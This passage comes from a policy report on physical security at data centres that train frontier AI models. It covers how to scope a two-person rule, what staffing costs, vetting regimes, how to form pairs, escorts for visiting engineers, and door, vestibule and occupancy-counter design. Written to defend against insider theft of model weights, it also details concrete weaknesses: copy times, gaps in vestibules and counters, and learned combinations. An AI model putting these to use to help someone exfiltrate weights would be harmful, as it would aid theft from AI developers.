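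Most operators already follow general security standards. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines several of the most widely used, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, to find which of their assumptions fail at sites that train frontier models. Certification under one of these standards does not by itself show that a site prevents lone work. Some general catalogues include a two-person rule, but its scope can be much narrower than in the SL5 draft. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026) applies its rule to "highly-sensitive areas", such as a safe or a high-security cage.

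### A test for scope

A site can choose a scope between a single cage and an entire Red Zone by asking, for each job, whether one person left alone for the length of the job could copy, alter or disable something whose loss is unacceptable. This test applies the Air Force's idea of opportunity before the work starts instead of after a violation.

The owner must first decide which losses are unacceptable. Thiergart and colleagues leave a similar choice open for construction rules, which depend on whether a site wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage. A pump room with no route to the servers can stay outside the two-person rule if theft is the only concern, but the rule may have to cover it if a long stoppage would be unacceptable. Thiergart argued in her talk that sabotage could matter more as AI developers automate their own research, because a company might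 never recover from a badly timed delay.

Whether a job needs two people depends on everything the person can reach, whatever the work order describes. Neither a cleaner nor an engineer who has come to inspect a leaking pipe has a reason to open a server, but either one, left alone beside an unlocked cabinet, has the same access as a technician.

A short job can still be unsafe. Copying a one-terabyte model to a portable drive at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, well within the time of a typical repair, and moving a cable takes seconds. The assessor should also allow for the longest likely overrun, since a technician waiting for a spare part may be in the room for hours.

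The test can miss risks if the assessor looks at each job separately. A technician could copy an encrypted drive on one visit and obtain the key on another, and each visit would look harmless. Managers should therefore also ask what the same person could do over several months of visiting alone. If nobody on the site knows the answer for a piece of equipment, it should stay under the two-person rule until somebody does.

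The table applies the test to ten common jobs at a site where both theft and long stoppages are unacceptable. The answers are judgements for a typical site and do not come from any standard. A site that adopts the SL5 draft would need two people for every job inside a Red Zone, regardless of the table's answers.

| Job | What one person could do | When one person may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an accelerator tray | Recover data left in memory, or fit an altered tray | Removal only, after a colleague has confirmed that the tray holds no data or keys |
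| Replacing a storage drive | Keep the old drive, or remove a healthy one | The drive is encrypted, its keys are out of reach and someone else checks the new one |
| Replacing a network switch | Copy traffic, or join networks that should be separate | The switch is not yet connected, and a pair will connect it |
| Repairing a management controller | Install software that survives a full reinstallation | The server is out of service, and a pair will check it before it returns |
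| Repairing a coolant loop | Stop many machines, or tamper with nearby servers | The work is outside the hall and a backup can carry the load |
| Replacing a power unit | Cut power to many machines, or tamper with nearby servers | The same conditions as for coolant |
| Laying or tracing cables | Attach a tap, or add a forbidden connection | The route is outside the hall and carries nothing sensitive |
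| Cleaning | Plug a device into an exposed port | Every cabinet is locked and alarmed |
| Testing the fire system | Disable detection, or trigger a shutdown | The panel is outside the hall and cannot unlock its doors or stop its machines |
| Repairing the badge system | Admit an accomplice, or erase entry records | The reader is off the live system, and a pair will reconnect it |

In an open server hall, all ten jobs need two people, mainly because of what else is in the room. The useful decisions are in the last column, and most involve locking things away, moving them elsewhere or having a pair check the work before the equipment goes back into use.

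The management controller belongs on the list even though it stores no weights. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code at this level can survive even the replacement of the disk, so a technician may need only a few minutes alone with a controller to install code that persists without a second visit.

Zones drawn around information can miss the risks from badge readers, pumps and fire panels. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a revised draft, classes building automation and door-access systems as operational technology, meaning equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. A badge server may have no network path to a model, so it could sit in a Black Zone, where the SL5 presence rule does not apply. But someone working on it alone could create a way into a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression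 as an open question. Until they settle it, a site should apply the scope test to plant rooms and security equipment as well as to rooms that hold data.

The draft also leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which affects how small a two-person zone can be. A cage works well for a few key-storage devices, because technicians can do most other work in the building without entering it. A large training system may fill a hall with thousands of connected accelerators, so a cage around it would be little smaller than the room. The cage would also leave out any cables that run beyond its walls.

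### Ways to make the zone smaller

Encryption reduces the need for two people most where technicians handle drives. If the keys are kept elsewhere, the main remaining concern is a replacement drive that has been tampered with. The SL5 draft would extend this protection to the rest of the system by requiring data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator and to be encrypted again before it leaves. Technicians would then be unable to read data passing through switches and cables.

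The hardware protections in current accelerators are not strong enough to replace the second person. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that commercial designs are not claimed to withstand physical attacks. Manufacturers therefore do not promise to stop a technician who tampers with the hardware. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders what AI security most needed. Protecting weights and code in hardware while they are in use ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Both would reduce what a lone technician could take, but they still need considerable work.

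The Weight Custody Manifest, a newer proposal from the company OPAQUE, would lock AI weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so a site cannot yet use it to justify sending one person into a hall alone.

Clearing equipment before work is more practical. Staff can move a job to another server, switch the faulty one off and let its main memory empty. They need to confirm that the memory is clear, since Guo and Tomlinson warn that badly cleared accelerator memory can expose one user's data to the next. Low-level software and some keys also stay in permanent storage when the power is off. If only the technician doing the repair confirms the clearing, the site is again relying on one person.

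A site can also reduce the time that two people spend in the hall by moving some work out of it. Two people might remove a faulty tray and take it to a workshop, where one technician looks for the fault. The tray must hold nothing secret when it leaves. If it comes back, the site must treat it as a new part from an unknown supplier, because a technician working alone has ample time to alter it. It may be cheaper to use repaired trays elsewhere and never return them to a Weight Enclave.

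Designers can do the same for building equipment by putting pumps, valves and power units behind a wall, so that a cooling engineer can service them without entering the server hall. This is much easier before construction than after, which is one reason to apply the scope test during design.

Some zones need to last only as long as a job. The NRC's *§ 37.47 Security zones*, a binding US rule for holders of larger quantities of radioactive material, requires temporary security zones where necessary for activities such as maintenance. A data centre could similarly require two people in a corridor only while a trolley of failed drives is passing through it.

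Robots could reduce the number of visits, but the SL5 draft would make them awkward to use. It bans wireless devices in Red Zones and excludes cameras, and many robots rely on both. The site would need an exception or a wired robot that navigates without a camera. Robots also shift some of the risk from technicians to whoever controls the robots, since one remote operator could do what the two-person rule stops one technician from doing. People will still have to go in to repair robots when they break down.

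The most radical option is to design a site that needs little maintenance access. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that run only finished models, with fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND thinks they can be built with proven technology but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them less suitable for general use. A company that changes its models and equipment every few weeks would find them hard to use.

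### The staffing cost

A post staffed round the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each employee works 1,800 hours after leave, the post needs about 4.9 people, and a permanent pair needs about ten. A facility can instead send in a pair only when there is a job. With 5,000 repairs a year at 1.5 hours each, the second person adds 7,500 hours, or about four people's work.

These figures are illustrative, because the number of repairs varies greatly between sites. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, but they give no measured rate. If every failure needed one visit, daily and hourly failures would match the first and last rows of this table. Some failures need no visit, since software can restart a stalled process or work around a failed disk.

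| Repairs a year | Second-person hours | Equivalent full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| 365 (one a day) | 548 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 4.2 |
| 8,760 (one an hour) | 13,140 | 7.3 |

A permanent second post adds 4.9 people. This is the figure to compare with the four people in job-based pairing, because the ten in a permanent pair include the first technician and the four do not. In a single hall, pairing by job therefore saves less than one person at 5,000 repairs a year and about four at 1,000.

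The saving grows with the number of rooms. Four halls with a permanent pair in each would need about 39 people, even if there were no work to do most of the time. If the same 5,000 repairs were spread over the four halls and staff went in only for jobs, the repairs would fill the working hours of about eight people, counting both members of each pair. The staffing budget therefore depends heavily on what "at all times" means in the SL5 draft.

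The rule costs more when a supplier's engineer does the repair and does not count towards the pair, because the site must then provide two people of its own. For 5,000 repairs, that takes 15,000 staff hours, or about eight full-time people who mostly watch. The site could well spend less by training and vetting its own technicians to do the repairs.

All these figures count hours of work and ignore when faults occur. One pair doing 7,500 hours of repairs in a year of 8,760 hours would be busy 86 percent of the time. If faults occur at random and repair times vary widely, the usual queueing formula multiplies the average repair time by the busy fraction divided by the idle fraction, which gives an average wait of about nine hours before work on a fault begins. A second round-the-clock pair would cut the average wait to about 20 minutes but would need another ten people.

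Batching repairs usually works better than adding a second pair. If entry, briefing and signing out take half an hour of every 1.5-hour job, five repairs in one visit would take 5.5 hours instead of 7.5. The second person's yearly total would then fall from 7,500 hours to 5,500, or about three people's work. A site could also do most of this work in the daytime, when it has more qualified staff to choose from.

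Batching works only if repairs can wait. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can set off a chain of faults that halts a training run lasting weeks. They recommend keeping spare hardware, saving progress regularly and using software that repeats only the lost part of a calculation. With these in place, a fault at night can wait for the day shift. At 5,000 failures a year, a site would have up to about 14 machines waiting for repair if it sent in a pair daily, or up to about 96 if it sent one in weekly. Idle accelerators are expensive, so a large site will probably prefer daily visits.

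Leaks, overheating and fire alarms cannot wait for the next scheduled visit, so two qualified people must be available at any hour. A site with too few people for a full night shift could keep one technician on site and a second on call nearby. It would need to decide in advance which systems the first technician may shut down from outside the room while waiting for the second.

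## Vetting people and deciding who may be paired

A second technician protects the equipment only if they are unlikely to join the first in stealing. Employers cannot tell this from the technician's presence alone, so they check people before giving them access, watch for changes afterwards, and choose who works with whom.

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the master key that lets computers verify entries in the domain name system, and its staff handle the key mostly by hand. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that negligent vetting would jeopardise multi-person control, which it calls "one of the core concepts in key management".

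Vetting can find a fraud conviction or heavy debts, but a foreign agent may have neither. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which covers how AI companies should report the risks of models they use in-house, accepts thorough vetting as evidence that a company has its insiders under control. It adds that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. A site therefore still needs a second person to catch what vetting misses, though vetting makes it less likely that this person is corrupt too.

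### Reliability programmes for nuclear work

The strictest checks apply to people who work with nuclear weapons. The Air Force requires every member of a two-person team to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which the Department of Defense sets for all the services. The program classifies jobs as critical or controlled. Critical positions, such as missile technician, involve both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it. Controlled positions, such as guard, involve access without that knowledge and require a less extensive background investigation.

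A certifying official, usually the candidate's commander or someone the commander has chosen, decides whether to admit the candidate. The official considers the background investigation and personnel file, and interviews the candidate. A medical authority reviews the candidate's health records and advises on anything that could affect judgement or reliability.

Continuous evaluation begins after certification. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report anything that casts doubt on a member's reliability. Members must report changes in their circumstances, including treatment by an outside doctor. They also take random drug tests. Grounds for removal include drug misuse, alcohol problems, serious misconduct, negligence at work, a suicide attempt and any physical or mental condition that impairs judgement. The official can suspend a member while looking into a concern, or decertify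 them. A technician whose new medicine causes drowsiness may stay away from weapons until the course of medicine ends, with no finding against them.

The US Department of Energy runs a similar scheme, the Human Reliability Program (HRP), for people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material. It is a closer model for an AI company than the military's version because contractors operate most of the department's weapons laboratories and plants, so many people in the programme work for private organisations.

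The programme's rules are in part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As they stood in early 2025, each member needed the department's highest clearance and had to pass four annual reviews, by a supervisor, medical staff, management and the department's security office. The medical assessment included a psychological evaluation. Members took random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and anyone with a confirmed breath-alcohol reading of 0.02 percent was sent home and barred from the work for 24 hours. Some members also had a counterintelligence evaluation, which could include a polygraph test.

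The regulation lists behaviour that supervisors should treat as a concern, from threats to destroy property to everyday signs of trouble such as recurring money problems, unusual stress, uncontrolled anger, repeated absence and marked changes in mood. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must take them off the work at once, without waiting for proof. The person can later challenge a decision to revoke their certification and ask for a hearing.

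Both programmes assess whether someone is fit for the work now as well as whether they were trustworthy when hired. This matters for pairing because an honest technician who is drunk, exhausted or distracted by a divorce makes a poor observer. The two people in a room also see more of each other's behaviour than any investigator does, so they contribute to the vetting if they trust the reporting system enough to report concerns.

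### The internet's root key

PTI shows what a non-military organisation can do without its own investigators or a medical programme. Its policy covers everyone who can materially affect the key, including system administrators, the people who control the safes and the witnesses who attend key ceremonies. To the extent that the law in the person's country allows, each must pass three checks:

- **Criminal history:** felonies, misdemeanours and government watch lists.
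- **References:** from people who know the candidate professionally.
- **Finances:** credit and other financial records.

PTI repeats the checks at least every five years. The policy also lists findings that require PTI to consider rejecting a candidate, or removing someone from a role, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Some findings, such as a conviction for fraud, perjury or tax evasion, count only if they happened in the past five years. Others count however old they are, including any conviction for a crime involving computers, weapons or force. Money trouble counts if it forms a pattern, and bankruptcy, late payments to many creditors and debts sent to collection agencies are evidence of one. Failing to make a good-faith effort to disclose any of this is also a ground for rejection.

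None of the findings leads to automatic rejection. Human resources staff must first discuss a bad result with the candidate, who may explain that the record belongs to somebody else or that the debts came from a medical bill. They must then pass the result to security and legal staff, who decide what to do.

When national law or other difficulties leave a background check incomplete, PTI may ask for professional references. Applicants also sign a declaration covering the past fifteen years. It includes investigations for dishonesty as well as convictions, which is more than many official records would show, but it relies on the applicant's honesty. Anyone who lies risks removal if the lie is discovered, though that would do little to deter a spy who expects to leave after one theft.

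The main weakness is the five-year interval. Someone who runs up gambling debts a month after passing a check could keep their role for almost five years before the next scheduled one. A manager reviews the list of role-holders every year, but the policy does not require new criminal or financial searches as part of that review. A five-year interval may be acceptable at a site with few key ceremonies and many participants, but data centre technicians may enter sensitive rooms every day, so they have far more opportunities to misuse their access between checks.

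### SL5's Sensitivity Levels

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closer to the nuclear programmes in how often it calls for repeat checks. It would have a company assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of model weights. The company would review each position's level every year and whenever its duties changed significantly.

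People at every level would complete a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the US government's long questionnaire for national security positions. It covers topics such as past addresses, foreign contacts, finances and criminal record. The private version would rely on sources that a company can lawfully consult. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company would also interview the candidate and their references about the candidate's character and reliability.

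The level also determines what people must agree to. SenL-3 adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds special rules for custodians and restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company. Monitoring rises from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest levels to intensive scrutiny of how SenL-5 holders use the most restricted systems.

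The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern or they moved to a higher level. A SenL-5 technician would be rescreened about nine times in ten years, compared with twice under PTI's minimum. A pool of 20 such technicians would need 18 or 19 rescreenings a year, so somebody would be working on one most of the time.

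The levels don't fit maintenance work well. SenL-5 is for people entrusted with weights, but the draft also requires it for entering a Red Zone without an escort. A cooling engineer who never logs in to a computer would need the same level to enter unescorted as someone who handles the weights. The same vetting is reasonable, since both could reach the equipment, but the company should not let the level give the engineer any authority over the weights. It could keep separate lists of who may enter the room, who may open which equipment and who may approve an operation on a model.

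Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions and pass/fail criteria to a separate framework document. They also allow provisional access during vetting if there are compensating controls, which they leave to the same document.

The table compares the four regimes. A dash means that the rules described above include no such check.

| | PRP | HRP | Root key | SL5 top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
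| Background | Government investigation, personnel file and interview | Government investigation and clearance | Criminal, reference and financial checks | Disclosure form, and interviews with the candidate and references |
| Health | Review of medical records | Annual medical and psychological assessment | – | – |
| Drugs and alcohol | Random drug tests | Random tests for both, at least yearly | – | – |
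| Renewal | Continuous evaluation | Annual reviews | At least every five years | Every 13 months, or after a warning sign |
| Who decides | Certifying official | Energy Department certifying official | Security and legal staff | Left to a separate document |

### What a private employer cannot check

A company cannot copy the nuclear programmes in full because much of their strength comes from government powers. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars most employers from asking about disabilities or requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. Once someone has started work, any examination must be related to the job and necessary for the business. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act generally bars employers from obtaining or using family medical history. A private form modelled on the SF-86 therefore has to leave out or postpone the government's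 questions about mental health.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff, though the government may test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. Employers may lose little from this restriction, since the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

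Other laws let a company make a check but require it to tell the candidate. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report needs the candidate's written permission and must provide a copy before rejecting them because of it. In California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of an outside firm's inquiry, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the US legal and policy journal Just Security. An assessment of whether a candidate might be a spy is much less useful if the candidate can read it. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such disclosure duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

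Thiergart and colleagues list whether staff in California and Illinois can feasibly be monitored as an open question. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, which affects entry systems as well as vetting. The draft also doesn't settle on a standard for screening non-US citizens and staff in overseas offices to the same depth.

The most serious gap is information that a company cannot get even with the applicant's consent. It cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a known foreign intelligence officer. It may also be unable to verify a degree, a job or a police record in a country whose government is the suspected adversary. An applicant who lies on a private form normally risks only losing the job, whereas lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime.

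A candidate may not be who they claim to be. *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026), from INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security community, notes that private partners have no identity framework equivalent to the government's. It identifies support staff, including those in IT and administration, as a gap. At a data centre, these staff may issue badges or run the door system, so the site should check their identities as carefully as a technician's.

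Government help could close part of the gap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest information-sharing arrangements, new legal powers, or classified contracts that would let a company's staff obtain official clearances. They describe their own levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance and leave open whether that is enough. Gekker and colleagues argue that only the government can provide the counterintelligence support that SL5 needs. Their agenda includes enhanced background checks among its priorities, but the experts they consulted did not rank them in the top ten.

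In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation about access. The company would then have to act on advice it could not examine, and the employee might have no way to correct a mistake. Any such arrangement needs a way to appeal to someone who can see the file.

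### Rules for making up a pair

Vetting determines who may enter, but somebody still has to decide which two people go in together. The published standards give little guidance on this choice. The SL5 draft repeats one suggestion from NIST's control catalogue, that organisations consider rotating dual-authorisation duties to reduce the risk of collusion. The other rules below follow from the ways a pair can fail.

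Both people must be competent in the job on the work order. A site can list tasks, such as replacing a drive or repairing a coolant loop, and record who has shown they can spot a wrong step in each. Watching a job requires less skill than doing it, so the second person might qualify by picking out deliberate errors in a practice repair. More people would then be eligible than if the site accepted only those who could do the repair themselves.

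Two provisional members should never work together. A provisional member is someone whose vetting is incomplete, or who is so new that nobody at the site knows their normal behaviour. A foreign intelligence service that placed two recruits in the same intake would want them paired. In rooms that hold weights or keys, it is safer not to count a provisional member as one of the required two, and to have them learn the work as a third person under two qualified colleagues.

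Neither person should control the other's pay, appraisal or shifts. A junior technician who sees their manager pocket a drive has to choose between reporting it and staying on good terms with the person who writes their review. Juniors also hesitate to point out a superior's honest mistakes, which weakens the rule even when the manager is honest. If the shift leader is the only other qualified person on a small night shift, the site could bring in someone from another department. Whatever the pairing, the site should let staff report a colleague without going through their own manager.

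Close personal ties are another reason to keep two people apart. John Walker built his spy ring from a friend and relatives, whom he could approach with less risk than strangers. Managers can ask staff to declare relatives, partners, housemates and anyone they owe money to, and avoid those pairings without treating the relationship as misconduct. They should also check who recommended whom, because an insider can bring in an accomplice through a referral scheme.

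Rotation makes it harder for two people to build the trust that a conspiracy needs, and harder for existing conspirators to arrange a shift together. Twelve technicians can form 66 different pairs, so if managers drew the pairs at random, two particular conspirators would have a one in 66 chance of sharing a given job. That is good protection for a rare job, such as opening a key-storage device once a year. Rotation cannot replace vetting, however, because conspirators who could use any visit would expect to work together about four times a year if there were 250 visits.

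When a site rotates pairs, someone outside the maintenance team should assign them, and technicians should learn who their partner is as late as practical. The site should record every request to swap shifts, because someone who keeps trading into the same colleague's shifts defeats the rotation. Rotation can also make strange behavior harder to spot, since people who work together often are better at noticing it in each other. Rotating within a stable group of ten or so keeps some of that familiarity.

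Where possible, the two should work for different employers. A single employer could give both people the same instruction, either to hide a fault from its customer or because a foreign government had put it under pressure. The root key ceremonies guard against this by including trusted community representatives from outside ICANN and PTI. Many AI developers rent space in buildings run by other firms, so the developer and the building's operator could each provide one technician. Both technicians would need the same vetting, and the developer would have to accept that an outsider would see its equipment up close.

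These rules can conflict when few people are available. Competence and complete vetting should come first, because a pair without them does not meet the definition of two-person integrity. A site can first drop the rule that the two people must have different employers. If it often has to break the other rules to fill a shift, its pool of eligible people is too small.

### The manufacturer's engineer

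The hardest case is a visiting engineer repairing a machine that only the manufacturer fully understands. The Air Force would send a two-person team in with the engineer. The SL5 draft calls for one SenL-5 escort and "two authorized individuals", so site staff in a hurry might count the engineer and the escort as the two.

The draft's wording suggests that someone under escort does not count as the second person. It builds on a NIST control, and Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's explanation that people without the required clearance, approval or need to know are to have an escort who holds "appropriate physical access authorizations". Someone who needs an escort therefore lacks an authorisation that the escort has, and it would be odd to count that person as authorised under the next clause. By the same reasoning, a SenL-4 employee cannot be the second person, because the draft requires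 an escort for them. The wording is still loose enough that a site could dispute this reading, so the final standard should state that people under escort do not count.

The purpose of the rule supports the same answer. If a visitor had only one escort, no qualified person would be watching that escort. An attacker would then need to corrupt only one vetted person and could send an accomplice in as the visitor.

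Other organisations' visitor rules can be misleading models for a two-person rule. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, lets someone who is not on the list of people allowed in unescorted enter a Top Secret area if one person from the list escorts them and a visitor log records the visit. This ordinary escort rule protects only against the visitor. PTI requires "Trusted Persons" to directly supervise unvetted contractors at all times, but that could mean two people or just whoever is on duty.

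PTI also lets a contractor who meets the same functional and security criteria as staff fill a trusted role, so an outsider can count toward the two-person rule. An AI company could similarly put a few named engineers from its main supplier through SenL-5 vetting and rescreening. This makes sense for an engineer who visits every week, but little sense for a specialist who comes once. The supplier may also object to another company investigating its employees or restricting their later careers.

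Escorts need to understand a repair to supervise it fully, and vetting the engineer does not remove that need. If only the engineer understands the repair, two escorts can stop them from stealing a drive but not from making a harmful change that looks like a normal step. A second engineer from the same manufacturer would understand the work but might have the same harmful instructions. The site can have its own technicians study a written list of the steps in advance, but for some equipment the only adequate safeguard is to keep the machine away from secrets until somebody else has tested it.

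| Person | Do they count towards the two? |
|---|---|
| Fully vetted technician who knows the job | Yes |
| Fully vetted employee who does not know the job | Only while nobody opens or changes equipment |
| The first technician's manager | Only if nobody else is available and the site reviews the job afterwards |
| Employee whose vetting is incomplete | No, but they may attend as a third person |
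| Visiting engineer under escort | No |
| Visiting engineer who has passed the same vetting | Yes, if the other person can follow the work |
| Guard at the door | No |

The second row is looser than the strict definition of two-person integrity and borrows from the military rule for no-lone zones around keyed equipment.

### Objections to vetting

Privacy is the most immediate objection to vetting. A technician who only replaces drives may have to disclose debts, foreign friends and travel plans to an employer, accept monitoring and live with restrictions after leaving. Collecting this information also creates a security risk, because a foreign service that steals the files can look up who has money problems and approach them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

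A company can reduce the harm by collecting less information and keeping it for less time. PTI keeps the details confidential, limits how long results are kept to five years and requires destroying them so that no one can reconstruct them. The SL5 draft does worse, since it would give even SenL-1 staff a disclosure packet modelled on the government's form. Only people who can reach sensitive equipment need to answer the most intrusive questions. Moving equipment out of the protected zone also helps, because fewer people then need the top level.

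Vetting can also be discriminatory. Checks for foreign influence fall most heavily on immigrants, and US law restricts private employers from rejecting people because of national origin or, in many cases, citizenship. Exceptions exist where the government itself imposes a security requirement, but a company adopting a voluntary standard cannot assume they apply. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The proportion may be quite different among data centre technicians, but the SL5 presence rule covers researchers' offices as well as server halls.

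Just Security recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. US arms-export rules already do this in part, by allowing organisations in certain cases to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. This is fairer than a ban by nationality, though somebody with elderly parents in China will still face more questions than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio. Managers should treat such a tie as a reason to ask further questions, and should record the reasons for their decision. They should apply the same principle to pairing, because a rule against pairing two people from the same country would sort staff by national origin, even if it seemed to reduce the risk of shared pressure.

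Export law can override a company's own judgement. Letting a foreign national see controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to their country and may need a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, who lost access until the department lifted it on 30 June. A site whose only qualified pair included one of those employees might have been unable to make a repair, which is a practical reason to keep spare qualified people in the pool.

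Health checks can also make people afraid that they will lose their job if they see a psychiatrist. Some will then avoid treatment, leaving the employer with a less reliable technician and no warning. The nuclear programmes address this by treating temporary removal separately from a finding that someone is unreliable. A company that cannot lawfully examine most of its staff can still let anyone step out of paired work for a week on full pay, without giving a medical reason.

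Finally, vetting slows hiring. Suppose that checks take four months and one technician in five leaves each year. A pool of 20 would lose four people a year, and each position would stay empty for four months, so the pool would be short by an average of 1.3 people. The site can plan for that by keeping one or two extra qualified technicians, or by starting recruits on equipment outside the Red Zone.

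Provisional access to the sensitive rooms would remove the delay, but it would also let a planted recruit in early. US federal vetting offers a better model because, according to RAND, it treats fitness for employment and eligibility for a clearance as separate questions. A company can likewise hire a technician first and decide on access later, and someone who is denied access can keep a job elsewhere in the building.

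## Locks, doors and sensors that stop one person entering alone

Once managers have chosen a pair, locks and sensors can stop either member from entering alone by checking that two authorised people are present. They do little to keep the two in sight of each other, and they cannot test whether either understands the job.

### Doors that need two credentials

The simplest device is a door that opens only when two people identify themselves within a few seconds of each other. The Secure Controls Framework calls for separate cards, keys or PINs, so neither person has everything needed to get in. Placing the two readers several metres apart, like the key slots in a Minuteman launch centre, makes it harder for one person to use both.

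An open door shows only that somebody used two valid credentials. A technician could borrow a colleague's card and PIN, or the colleague could help open the door and then leave. A fingerprint reader prevents the use of a borrowed card, but it doesn't prevent the colleague from leaving after the door opens.

The walls matter as much as the door, because someone could climb past the door through a false ceiling or under a raised floor. Factories that make bank cards also have rooms where staff work every day but nobody may be alone. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Card Production and Provisioning Physical Security Requirements* (2016), the payment card industry's rules for these factories, covers false ceilings and raised floors. The Council's later bulletin, *Card Production Errata, AOCs, ROCs, and FAQ* (2022), announced version 3.0.1, so some of the older time limits may no longer apply.

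### Interlocking vestibules

An ordinary door stays open long enough for a third person to slip in behind the pair. An interlocking vestibule, or mantrap, prevents this with two doors separated by a small space. Opening one door locks the other until the first has closed, according to the door-hardware site iDigHardware. Sensors or a guard can then check who is in the space before the inner door opens.

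Thiergart and colleagues would require vestibules at every Red Zone entrance and exit, with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect anyone following an authorised person through.

A vestibule that admits one person at a time conflicts with a rule that nobody may be alone inside. The first technician waits alone in the protected room while the second comes through, and the last to leave is alone until the vestibule is free. If each passage takes 30 seconds, every visit includes about a minute of lone access, which is long enough to move a cable. The SL5 wording does not resolve this. A site could build a vestibule that admits exactly two people, or keep the single-person vestibule and add an empty lobby between it and the racks, where the first person waits. The door from the lobby to the racks would require two credentials.

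A loaded trolley can also defeat a floor scale because it can weigh more than a person, and somebody could hide behind a tall crate. Card factories pass materials through a "goods-tools trap", a small room with two doors. A worker puts the package inside and closes the first door, which switches a motion detector back on. The second door can open only if nothing in the trap is moving. A data centre could pass spare trays through a similar trap and keep its vestibule for people.

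### Counting the people inside

A vestibule controls arrivals, but one partner may leave later, so the access system also has to keep a running count of the people inside. The PCI Security Standards Council required an alarm if the number of authorised employees in a high-security area fell below two for more than a minute. It also required at least two in any separate room in use within that area. For example, if three technicians are in a hall and two of them go into a locked cage inside it, the third is left alone in the hall even though the count for the whole area is still three.

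The count must leave out escorted visitors, who cannot be one of the required two.

Card factories protect the count of people in a room in several ways. Once someone has used a card to enter, the system refuses that card at the entrance until it has registered an exit, so nobody can pass it back for someone else to use. The count changes only after the person has passed all the way through. Motion detectors sound an alarm if anything moves while the count is zero. They can detect an intruder in a room that should be empty, but if one of two people slips out and the count stays at two, the site needs a sensor that counts the people in the room to detect that someone is alone.

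Even a good occupancy counter makes mistakes. If two people entered and left on each of 5,000 repair visits a year, they would make 20,000 passages. If the system miscounted one in a thousand, guards would have to correct it 20 times a year. Anyone who can reset the count to two can also hide the fact that someone is alone in the room, so a reset should require two people, one of whom has looked inside.

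An alarm also helps only if somebody responds in time. Thiergart and colleagues set a response limit of 5 minutes where protected material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is in approved containers. A hall of running servers is probably closer to open storage. At one gigabyte per second, a lone technician could copy 300 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model in 5 minutes and 900 in 15. Counting people therefore works better as a backup to a door that keeps pairs together than as the main defence.

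A counter does not detect whether the two people can see each other. Counting people separately in smaller areas, such as aisles with their own doors, would come closer to a no-lone zone. The two technicians still have to watch what each other is doing.

### Cabinets with two locks

A cabinet with two locks and split combinations, like a military key safe, shows that two people were there when it was opened, but it doesn't keep either of them there afterwards. In a card factory's vault, an alarm sounds if the door stays open for more than 60 seconds. A server repair would always trigger that alarm, so a data centre might instead have both technicians present their badges again every ten minutes while the cabinet is open.

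Split combinations also restrict which staff can work together. If six of twelve technicians know one combination and the other six know the second, only 36 of the 66 possible pairs can open the cabinet. If a night shift has two people from one group and one from the other, and that one person is ill, the remaining two cannot open it. People who open the same cabinet together every week may also learn each other's combinations by watching.

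Each time a combination holder leaves, the site must change every combination that person knew. This takes a few minutes for one cabinet of key-storage devices but would take days for 500 racks, so electronic locks that require two badges would be more practical there. These locks need the same protection as the doors, because anyone who controls the locks' software can open them.

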